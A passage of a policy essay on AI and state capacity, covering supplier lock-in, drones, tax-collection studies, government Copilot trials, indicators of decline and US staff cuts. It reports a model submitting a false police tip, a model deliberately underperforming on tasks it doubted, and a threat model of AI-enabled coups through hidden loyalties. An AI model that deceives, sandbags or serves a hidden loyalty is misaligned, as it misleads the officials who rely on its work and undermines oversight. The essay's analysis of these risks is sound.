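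German police forces are in a weaker position. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a five-year contract for Palantir's software, worth about €25 million, in March 2025, before any state law allowed them to use it. The state was therefore committed to paying whether or not its parliament agreed. Parliament passed the law that November. Yet German authorities have kept control of how the police use the software. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's rules for automated data analysis were too broad, and gave the state until the end of September to rewrite them. Hesse did so and kept the software, so a state can evidently regulate a supplier even when it would struggle to replace it.

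Palantir did not cut off service in any of these disputes, and it has good reason not to, since governments are among its best customers. Price increases are a more likely problem. A police force that needs a year to leave Palantir will accept a large increase at renewal, and a smaller force might need longer than New York did.

### Drones in private hands

A state could also lose some of its control over organised force if other people acquired weapons its police could not stop, even if it had no dispute with a supplier. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap AI-guided drones will weaken fragile countries in this way. Small groups could strike power stations or water plants far from where they live. In the worst-hit regions, the state would still exist in name but no longer provide security, which is close to hollowing out.

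Its two main examples are from June 2025. Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before a bombing campaign. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in lorries and hit bombers there. It had trained the software that recognised the bombers on photographs of a museum aircraft. These examples are weak evidence about what a gang or a militia could do, because both attackers were states with excellent intelligence services. Ukraine's president said that its operation took more than eighteen months to prepare, and people flew the drones for the last part of the journey.

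Private groups already use ordinary drones. In August 2025 a police helicopter came down during an operation against coca growers in Antioquia, Colombia, and 13 officers died. Officials said dissident guerrillas had attacked it with a drone, though nothing suggests that AI guided the drone.

AI guidance would help such groups. Police can often stop a drone by jamming the radio link to its pilot, but a drone that steers itself needs neither the link nor a skilled pilot. Explosives and good information about targets would still be hard to get. The state would begin to lose capacity well before an armed group governed anything. If the police stopped flying to a valley because they expected to be shot down, the state would have lost its reach there, much as it did in Lee's border provinces. That is close to open conflict, however, and a government would at least know it was happening.

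### False tips and quiet failures

Police also need accurate information, and AI can corrupt it by accident. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. The tip did no known harm because it was marked as spam. The police objected mainly to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable".

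One spam message is very weak evidence about state capacity, but it does show that a model can put false information into a police system without being asked to deceive the police. Detectives have to spend hours on a believable tip, and some false tips would send officers to an innocent person's home. If such tips became common, detectives would start to ignore everything sent through the website, including messages from real witnesses. A hostile state could try to cause this, at much less risk than in the cyber operations against Ukraine.

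Failures inside the police or army could be harder to spot. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on tasks it had ethical doubts about. This matters to a state staffed by AI because commanders plan around what they think their forces can do. When the KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991, its commanders knew at once that they couldn't count on it. An open refusal by a model would be just as easy to notice, and the army could overrule the model, replace it or reconsider the order. But if the model accepted the task and did it badly, the army would believe it had a capability that it lacked, perhaps until a war began.

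Testing before deployment is the obvious safeguard. The defence department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude by giving it realistic work prompts and comparing its answers with those of people and other models. This should catch a model that is generally bad at the job. It could miss one that handles routine files well but a few kinds of order poorly, unless the tests include those orders.

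### Coups, in which capacity changes hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They think a very small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy, in one of three ways. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and hack into the army's machines. All three would require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the paper was written, so the authors rely mainly on an argument about incentives, supported by some laboratory demonstrations of models that hide their aims.

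After such a coup, the police would still make arrests and the army would still fight, possibly better than before. The state would still be able to use force, but under new command, so its capacity would have been captured rather than eroded. In a hollowed-out state, the lawful government would still give orders, but they would have little effect.

Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. This would be easier if all the army's units relied on one company's software, because plotters who could disable that software would not have to win over the army's officers.

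Buying from several suppliers guards against both dangers, and Forethought recommends it for military AI. The US defence department has since done it for more ordinary reasons. Restrictions on use are harder to judge, because a limit that stops a would-be dictator also makes a lawful government depend on its supplier's judgement. Davidson and colleagues want developers to put rules against helping with a coup into their government contracts, and they value technically enforced terms because no single leader can remove them. Hegseth objected to Anthropic's restrictions for much the same reason, saying the company wanted "veto power" over military operations.

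Anthropic's limits were a poor test of this because they were only written terms and could not have stopped anyone. A parliament could write similar limits into law and have its own inspectors check the models. The army would then answer to the courts for how it used AI, and the limits would still apply if it changed supplier.

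## Evidence that states adapt and that technology strengthens them

The American military replaced Claude in about seven months, and nobody has shown publicly that its operations suffered. States have adapted to new technology many times and can use it themselves, so AI might leave a government with more capacity than before. The clearest field evidence comes from tax collection, where researchers can measure the revenue.

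### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

Local governments in Ghana collect very little property tax, partly because their collectors can't find the properties. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed all 216 districts in 2017. In the average district, only about a quarter of properties had an official address and only 43% of tax bills were delivered. One bill gave the location only as "Opposite Presec School". Collectors' pay used up 64 of every 100 cedis they brought in.

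The researchers then ran a trial in Madina, a fairly prosperous municipality in the Greater Accra region. In March 2021, 56 collectors each received about 135 paper bills for one small area and had six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. The researchers randomly chose 28 of them to also carry a tablet with a map that guided them to each property. All 56 worked on the same terms, including an 8% commission.

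Collectors with only paper delivered an average of 81 bills and collected 829 cedis. Those with tablets delivered 102 bills (27% more) and collected 1,685 cedis (103% more). A smaller pilot in 2019 found gains of 32% in bills delivered and 79% in money collected, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the result.

The tablets' map raised revenue much more than it raised deliveries. The tablets cut the time spent on each delivery by 48%, and collectors used the hours they saved for return visits. They learned which households had cash and knew about the tax, and concentrated on those. In the study's model, this learning explains about half of the gap between the gains in revenue and deliveries. Residents' opinions of the government were much the same with and without tablets, which suggests that people weren't paying simply because modern equipment made the government look more competent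 or more likely to punish them.

Households in the tablet areas also reported more bribery. The extra tax came from better-off households, while the extra bribes came mainly from poorer ones. The amounts are uncertain because people don't like to talk about bribes, and some of the survey questions were indirect. Bribes that households paid to stop a collector from coming back appear to have risen by about a fifth as much as tax payments did.

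The tablets held a map and a database, so this wasn't a trial of AI. The gain was also small in money, roughly $150 per collector, and six weeks is a short time. The 2017 survey gives some reason to think such gains can last. Districts that had used property databases or revenue software, for almost nine years on average, collected 78% more tax per person than similar districts without them. Better-run districts may be more likely to buy the software, which could explain some of the difference.

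### Fake firms in India

In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an AI model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state to find firms that existed only on paper. Inspectors visited firms the model flagged and found that it was usually right. The researchers also kept a random group of flagged firms off the inspectors' list to see what the visits achieved.

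The visits did not lead the tax department to cancel significantly more fraudulent registrations or recover significantly more tax. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and to the department's lack of a clear procedure for acting on the flags. Selection bias can arise when a model learns from frauds that an office has already caught, because it then tends to find the kind of firm that the office would have caught anyway.

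Ecuador had more success with a similar problem. According to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation*, Ecuador's tax authority identified the clients of "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent deductions, and the clients made back payments within three months. It probably helped that the clients were real businesses, since a tax office can recover money from a company with a bank account and premises but may find nothing to recover from a ghost firm.

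### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can increase coercive capacity comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. Their data covered 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*. Police forces bought more of the software in the three months after unrest in their area, and also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

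It is harder to tell whether the software reduced protest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favors protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect these places being richer or more modern.

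The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest. Their record of incidents comes from news reports, so if the areas with the closest surveillance of protesters also have the heaviest news censorship, some of the apparent fall in protest could be a fall in reporting. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Still, the police seem to have gained control while hiring fewer people, which is consistent with an increase in state capacity.

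### Generative AI in tax and benefit offices

Most AI in tax offices has done a single job, such as scoring returns for fraud risk. Generative AI can also draft letters, explain the rules and help with investigations. The IMF's *How AI Can Help Both Tax Collectors and Taxpayers* (2025) describes most such efforts as experimental, but Singapore's tax authority had already used a virtual assistant to halve call-centre inquiries.

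The largest sum comes from Britain, where the tax authority's chief digital officer told Bloomberg Tax that AI helps protect and recover at least £8 billion a year (TaxProf Blog, *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually*, 2025). The figure is impressive if true, but it doesn't show how much the authority would have recovered without AI. Very little of the £8 billion can have come from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work that the authority began giving to its staff only in October 2025.

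British departments have tested Copilot more carefully. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that 20,000 employees had access to it in a cross-government trial in late 2024, and that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. At the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, researchers surveyed users and a comparison group for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a working day. The trial focused on staff in central offices, so it provides little evidence on whether caseworkers with Copilot would decide more claims, or decide them better.

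Saving staff time doesn't always increase output. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 people and found that it saved most of them some time, mainly on writing, but some other tasks took longer. The department found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff at Ireland's central bank, which found that AI could improve performance significantly on some tasks but not on others. All these trials used models that are now well out of date. Today's agents can do far more office work than a 2024 assistant, and nobody has published a comparable trial of them in a benefits office.

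Better tools also help people who disagree with the tax office. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave some households access to a chatbot to help them appeal their property tax. The share who appealed without hiring an agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%, with a smaller increase among less-advantaged households. If the extra appeals correct wrong valuations, the tax becomes more accurate, although the office has more work.

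Across these studies, a tool added capacity when the organisation could act on what it produced. A collector in Madina who learned that a family could pay next Friday only had to return that day, and earned a commission for doing so. Chinese police had the officers and powers to act on what the cameras showed them, and strongly wanted to. The Indian inspectors confirmed a fraud but passed it to a department with no settled way of dealing with it, so a more accurate model would not have helped them much.

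### Earlier forecasts of the state's decline

In the 1990s, several writers expected technology and global markets to severely weaken the state. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), the political economist Susan Strange argued that world markets had become more powerful than the governments that once controlled them. James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg went further in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They predicted that encryption and digital cash would let high earners put their income beyond the reach of tax collectors, and that welfare states would run out of money.

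Linda Weiss argued in *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998) that this kind of forecast treated all states as alike. Governments in Japan and Taiwan, for example, had long worked with industry to move companies into new products and markets, and they could use the same links to help companies expand abroad. Globalisation could therefore make a capable government more useful. The Asian financial crisis, which hit South Korea in 1997, was awkward for this argument because the country had been a model of such cooperation. Weiss answered that its government had given up much of its control over investment before the crisis.

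Tax data mostly support Weiss's argument. The OECD reports that its members, mainly rich countries, raised an average of about 25% of GDP in tax in 1965, 33% in 2000 and 34% in 2023. Revenue held up after 2000 even as capital moved freely, the internet spread and private digital money emerged.

These figures are less of a problem for Strange than for Davidson and Rees-Mogg. Strange thought governments were interfering more in people's lives while losing control over what mattered most, such as stable money. A state in that position could still collect plenty of tax.

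The averages also don't show who paid the taxes. The typical corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s, as governments competed for investment. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Governments relied heavily on taxing wages and consumption, which can't move abroad as easily. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were therefore partly right that mobile income would escape taxation, but wrong that this would bring down the state.

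### How governments recovered lost revenue

Governments kept collecting taxes by finding someone other than the taxpayer who knew about the income and requiring that person to report it or pay the tax.

| Problem | Starting point | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting income tax from millions of American workers | Federal income tax, 1913 | Employers deduct tax from wages, 1943 | 30 |
| Savings in secret foreign accounts | OECD report on harmful tax competition, 1998 | Countries begin exchanging bank data under a common standard, 2017 | 19 |
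| Multinationals that book profits in tax havens | The same report, 1998 | First countries apply a 15% minimum tax, 2024 | 26 |

The starting points are debatable. Tax havens are much older than 1998, for instance, so the true delays for the last two were longer.

The American income tax at first affected few people. During the Second World War the number of taxpayers rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and no tax office could have collected a yearly payment from each of them. Deducting tax from wages let the tax office collect from employers instead.

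Tax offices took much longer to get data on foreign bank accounts because the banks were in countries that did not want to help. In 2010, after a scandal over Americans with secret accounts at the Swiss bank UBS, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on certain income from the United States unless they reported their American customers. The law overcame the resistance to sharing data, and about 50 jurisdictions began exchanging it under a common standard in 2017. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. Tax offices expect to begin exchanging similar data on crypto-assets in 2027, eighteen years after Bitcoin appeared.

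The minimum tax is meant to make havens less attractive. If a large multinational pays 5% on its profits in one country, another country can charge the remaining 10% needed to reach the 15% minimum, so the haven gains little by keeping its rate low. More than 130 countries and territories agreed to this in 2021. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the tax's main provisions after the United States threatened to retaliate. The 2021 agreement shows that governments can act together to tax mobile profits, but one powerful member can still take away much of the benefit. The new taxes on AI discussed earlier would face the same risk.

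### Whether institutions set the pace

If AI changes society slowly enough, governments may have time to adapt again. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. Better AI doesn't remove all the work of changing laws, connecting old computer systems and persuading staff.

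Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They ask whether trials could become faster without becoming unsafe, rather than concluding, as many people would, that AI won't change medicine soon. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

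The Indian study supports them, because the model was ready before the tax department was. Bullock and colleagues also expect a considerable delay before AI's abilities in tests lead to changes in practice, and mention a shortage of people who can install and manage it. Their worry about an absent Leviathan depends partly on this delay being longer in government than elsewhere.

Slow institutions could help or harm the state. They make sudden collapse seem less likely, since a ministry that takes five years to buy software can't hand over all its decisions in one year. But Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions, though a source of stability, need "serious reforms", and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

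### Slow repairs, weak states and stronger police

Slow change protects a government only if the people it deals with also change slowly. Someone with a chatbot can write a forty-page appeal to a court in an evening, without waiting for a new law, a procurement process or a trained workforce. In the flooding cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people changed their behaviour within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while many offices had done little more than issue guidance. The bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore slow offices much more than the people who write to them.

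The record of tax recovery has the same weakness. Governments waited nineteen years for bank data and never got back most of what they lost in the meantime. They could wait because their tax offices kept working and still had wages and sales to tax. A similar delay would be more dangerous if they were also losing auditors.

Some adaptations take less than a decade. New York City capped ride-hailing about seven years after Uber arrived, and the European Ombudsman changed how it takes complaints while a surge was still under way. Both could act alone. The slowest remedies needed other countries to agree, and AI can't do much about a government that refuses to sign. A public office facing a flood of appeals or a loss of expertise usually has an easier problem, because its own government can pay for more staff or better training.

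Weak states have adapted least. Many poor countries used to depend on import duties and lost some of that revenue when they opened up to trade. Thomas Baunsgaard and Michael Keen's *Tax Revenue and (or?) Trade Liberalization* (2005) found that rich countries had made up such losses from other taxes, while low-income countries had replaced at best about 30 cents of each dollar. The survey in Ghana found a similar pattern among districts. Only 17% used a property database or revenue software, and they tended to be the ones that already had more street addresses, more property valuations and better legal enforcement.

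This matters less for hollowing out, because a rich country has the courts, records and trained staff that make new tools useful. But its offices vary widely, and the one with the worst backlog may be the least able to adopt software that would reduce it. A government's average performance could improve while that office fell further behind.

Technology can also strengthen a state without necessarily making it better for its citizens. Madina collected more tax, and some of its poorer residents paid more bribes. In China, the state became better able to stop people from protesting, which points towards the despotic Leviathan.

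Police may also gain from AI more easily than a benefits office. They can use facial recognition to find someone in a crowd straight away, whereas a benefits office that refuses a claim usually has to give reasons and defend them on appeal. The drop in police hiring in China also leaves fewer officers who could refuse an order.

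## How to measure a loss of state capacity

Researchers built most measures of state capacity to compare countries over decades, so they are poorly suited to detecting whether a working office is losing its abilities. For example, Chinese police forces bought facial recognition and hired fewer officers. A force that does this may have become more capable, or it may have come to depend on its software supplier. The number of officers falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

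### How Hanson and Sigman estimate capacity

Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman infer it from 21 indicators, some more reliable than others. They include tax revenue as a share of GDP, the share of tax that comes from income, the frequency of censuses, military spending, police numbers and experts' ratings of the bureaucracy.

Their model assumes that each indicator reflects capacity plus some error:

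indicator = c + λ × capacity + error

Here c is the indicator's level when capacity is zero, and λ is how much it changes when capacity rises by one point. A computer searches through many combinations of c, λ and capacity, spending most of its time on those that fit the data best. This produces a range of plausible capacity scores for each country and year, with a best estimate in the middle. The method works even when data are missing, which matters because a typical country has figures for 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year.

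Hanson and Sigman's state capacity scores cover 177 states from 1960 to 2015 and range from −2.31 to 2.96. Hanson and Sigman checked the scores against an experiment in which other researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and timed their return. Countries that scored one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them 69 days sooner, even after adjusting for national income. The scores also agree fairly well with age heaping, the tendency of people to report their ages as round numbers.

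Of the indicators, the World Bank's rating of a country's official statistics correlates most closely with the overall score (0.83). The number of police officers per thousand people barely correlates with it (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak states may hire more police because they are in trouble, and that officers' skill and organisation may matter more than their number.

### What the index could miss

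The index ends in 2015, so it can't show anything about recent AI. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, an entry in a Swedish university's data catalogue, lists the index's last update as December 2020.

A current version would still struggle to detect a failure in one part of government. Suppose a country has 12 equally informative indicators, each with a typical error as large as the typical difference between countries. If one indicator fell by a full point and the other 11 didn't change, the model would lower the country's score by only 0.08. The standard margin of uncertainty around the score would be about 0.28. A benefits system could therefore collapse without a detectable change in the score.

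Several indicators also change very slowly. One reflects how long the country's territory has had a state, counting from the year 0. Another counts the years between censuses, so a missed census might not show up for a decade. The countries whose scores fell most between 1975 and 2015 were Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq, and all but Venezuela had been through a war. The index can identify a collapsed state, but that is little evidence that it can detect a quiet decline in a rich one.

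Eleven of the 21 indicators are expert ratings. In *The State Capacity Dataset*, Hanson and Sigman warn that an expert's view of a bureaucracy may depend on how fast the country's economy is growing. This could seriously distort the ratings if AI made an economy grow while its public offices got worse. Some of the most detailed ratings, including the World Bank's assessment of tax administration, cover only 72 countries, mostly poor ones.

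The indicators also do not distinguish between tax revenue from ten million payslips and the same revenue from five AI companies. A bureaucracy can receive the highest score for uninterrupted service even if it would stop working the day its AI supplier withdrew.

Choosing another index wouldn't solve these problems. *Measures of state capacity* compares seven common indices and finds that they correlate closely but can still lead to completely different statistical conclusions, because they disagree strongly about some countries. An index discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* bases its fiscal part on a government's credit rating and the extra interest that lenders charge it. Lenders react quickly to bad news, but they mainly care about being repaid, and a government can repay its debts while its benefits office is failing.

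### Eight indicators for individual offices

Figures from individual offices should show erosion sooner than a national score would. The table lists eight possible measures. Five are statistics that at least some governments already collect for other purposes. The three marked "new" are proposals based on the evidence about lost skills, AI profits and the replacement of Claude. Nobody has tested any of the eight as a measure of erosion caused by AI.

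| Capacity | Indicator | What it could detect | What could mislead | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Backlog divided by monthly output | An office falling behind | Fees or forms that keep people away | Many courts and agencies |
| Administrative | Share of appealed decisions reversed | Bad decisions | Wronged people who never appeal | Many courts, some benefits offices |
| Administrative | Results of drills with AI switched off | Lost skills, supplier dependence | Advance warning, easy files | None (new) |
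| Fiscal | Gap between tax owed and tax paid | Weaker assessment or collection | Auditors who miss the evasion | Some countries, often years late |
| Fiscal | Share of revenue from the five largest AI firms | Dependence on a few taxpayers | A short boom in AI profits | Tax offices could calculate it (new) |
| Coercive | Share of crimes solved | Weaker policing | Changes in which crimes people report | Most rich countries |
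| Coercive | Share of court orders carried out | Rulings that have no effect | Debtors who have no money | Patchy |
| Coercive | Time needed to replace a key supplier | Supplier dependence | Plans that nobody has tried | A few cases (new) |

An office could run the drill every year on a random set of old files. Caseworkers would naturally be slower, but it would be worrying if they made more wrong decisions than the year before, or if nobody knew how to decide some files. The drill should last several days, because people who are used to prompts may do badly on the first morning and then recover. Ukraine's grid engineers passed an unplanned test of this kind in 2015, when they restored power by hand within six hours.

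Tax offices estimate the tax gap partly by auditing randomly chosen taxpayers. If AI-generated invoices fooled the auditors, the estimated gap could shrink while the real one grew. A tax office could check for this by slipping invented returns with known frauds into the auditors' caseload and counting how many of the frauds they caught.

The share of tax revenue that comes from a few AI firms measures a risk to state capacity rather than a loss of it, since the tax office may still be collecting taxes well. In Ireland, which publishes a similar figure, the ten largest corporate taxpayers have provided more than half of corporation tax in recent years, and the tax office still works. But a government in that position has more to lose if one of those companies leaves or demands a concession.

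Murder is probably the best single category for measuring crimes solved, because the police learn about nearly all murders. With burglary, the police could look better just because fewer people reported the crime. Compliance with court orders is harder to track, since courts record their rulings but often don't know whether the winner was paid.

Officials can easily underestimate how long it would take to replace a supplier, especially one they chose themselves. The American military took about seven months to replace Claude, even though several rival companies wanted the work. A ministry could get a better estimate by moving one small function to another supplier and timing the move. There is a precedent in finance, where EU law has required banks since January 2025 to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

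### Faster decisions and fewer appeals

Suppose a benefits office starts using AI to draft its decisions. The average decision now takes 20 days instead of 60, and appeals fall by half. The minister calls it a success. These invented figures show two situations that would look the same from outside:

| | Before AI | After AI: real improvement | After AI: hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
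| Average time | 60 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of unappealed decisions that are wrong | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| All wrong decisions | 660 | 340 | 910 |

Most offices would publish only the first four rows. Even the success rate of appeals doesn't help distinguish the two cases, since it stays at 30% throughout. Yet the office makes about half as many mistakes as before in one case and 38% more in the other.

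Appeals could fall while errors rise for several reasons. A fluent refusal letter may persuade people they have no case. The office may have moved the appeal form to a page that few people find. Or the errors may favour claimants, who won't appeal against being paid too much.

The office can fill in the missing row of the table by drawing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and having experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the first result. A distinction from political science that Niu uses explains why this works. "Fire alarm" oversight, such as appeals, waits for outsiders to complain, whereas "police patrol" oversight, such as the random audit, actively looks for problems. The US unemployment insurance system already audits random samples of both paid and refused claims.

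Sampling 400 files before the office introduces AI and 400 after would probably be enough to show that the error rate had doubled from 4% to 8%. To have a good chance of confirming a fall from 4% to 2%, the office would need roughly 1,100 files each time. It has to do the first audit before it introduces AI, or it will have nothing to compare with.

Other records would help explain the result. If the office now approves more claims, fewer people have a reason to appeal, so it should count appeals per refusal. It should also record whether each error hurt the claimant or the taxpayer. A supervisor could test whether officials still check what they sign by planting mistakes in some drafts for test files and counting how many the officials notice. Niu also wants organisations to be able to log what evidence the software showed and what it left out, which would help an auditor trace a bad decision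 to a missing document.

These measurements all depend on keeping some people who can decide a case without the software. If the auditors use the same AI as the caseworkers, they may repeat its mistakes and find nothing wrong. An audit is also useful only if someone has to act on its findings, and no one had to act on the early warnings about Robodebt.

### AI, staff cuts and long decline

Even when there is reliable evidence that a government office has got worse, AI may not be the cause. The cause is especially hard to identify in the United States, where the government is adopting AI just after deep staff cuts and, by some accounts, half a century of decline.

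In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, Sitaraman (2025) measures the decline in state capacity from around 1970, with the moon landings as a symbolic high point. He describes fifteen causes, including gridlock in Congress, outsourcing and court rulings that restrict regulators. Civilian agencies employ about as many people as they did in the 1950s, although the population has more than doubled. He argues that capacity is much easier to break than to build, so a new government can't quickly repair what the last one damaged.

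Hanson and Sigman's index shows no such decline, ranking the United States 13th in 1970 and 14th in 2010. Other rich countries may have declined at the same pace, which a ranking would not show, or the index may be too coarse to detect the change. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Sitaraman counts deregulation as decline, but a government that chooses to regulate less has not necessarily lost the ability to regulate. Staff numbers are also an ambiguous measure of capacity, since a clerk with a computer can handle more files than a clerk could in 1955. Sitaraman's account is still a good reason to start any comparison well before 2022.

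The recent cuts are much easier to document. The federal civilian workforce shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%, in 2025, according to a watchdog's count reported by Rowland (2026), in *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*. By 2026 the totals looked calmer. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that people were leaving at about the usual rate and that hiring was about a quarter below normal. But the losses in some jobs were extreme:

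| Job | Hired, January to August 2026 | Usual number for those months |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' claims examiner | 6 | About 1,000 |
| Tax revenue agent | 1 | About 370 |
| Food inspector | 1 | Nearly 300 |

About 2,600 claims examiners have left since January 2025. If veterans wait longer next year, the shortage of examiners could explain the delay even if AI played no part. Something similar has already happened at the tax agency. According to the Civil Service Archive, which tracks changes to the federal workforce, a Brookings analysis attributed slower processing and worse phone service in the 2026 tax season to the 2025 cuts and instability.

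New staff don't necessarily know what their predecessors knew. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports that agencies have refilled 20,600 of the posts vacated under a scheme that paid people to resign. The government's personnel office disputed the analysis, saying that about 85% of the vacated posts had not been refilled. Neither figure measures how experienced the new staff are. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

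The cuts were a policy choice, but they reduce state capacity wherever the law still requires the work and too few people remain to do it. This could happen with federal inspection of meat plants.

To separate the effects of AI and cuts, researchers could sort similar offices into four groups and audit a random sample of decisions in each, before and after. Suppose the share of wrong decisions changed like this:

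| | No staff cuts | Staff cuts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | +1 point | +4 points |
| AI | No change | +8 points |

In these invented figures, offices with neither AI nor cuts got 1 point worse, which would reflect the long decline and anything else that affected every office. Compared with them, offices with only AI did 1 point better and offices with only cuts did 3 points worse. If the two effects added up, offices with both should be 3 points worse than before. They are 8 points worse, so the combination did 5 points of damage beyond the separate effects of AI and the cuts.

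Real offices aren't assigned to such groups at random. A ministry may give AI first to the offices it has just cut, or to those already in trouble, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Introducing the software to offices in a random order would largely solve this problem. Researchers would also need to know how many of each office's decisions the AI influences.

They would also need dependable staffing records. On 1 December 2026, Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had taken two dashboards offline as a precaution while it reviewed the data behind them. OPM has itself lost a third of its staff, as Heckman (2026) found in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*. According to a notice on OPM's official data page, *Workforce Changes*,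 the September figures for the defence department are incomplete. The quality of official statistics tracks capacity more closely than any other indicator in Hanson and Sigman's data, so lasting gaps would themselves be a warning sign. The dashboards may return soon, though, and the incomplete figures affect only one department.
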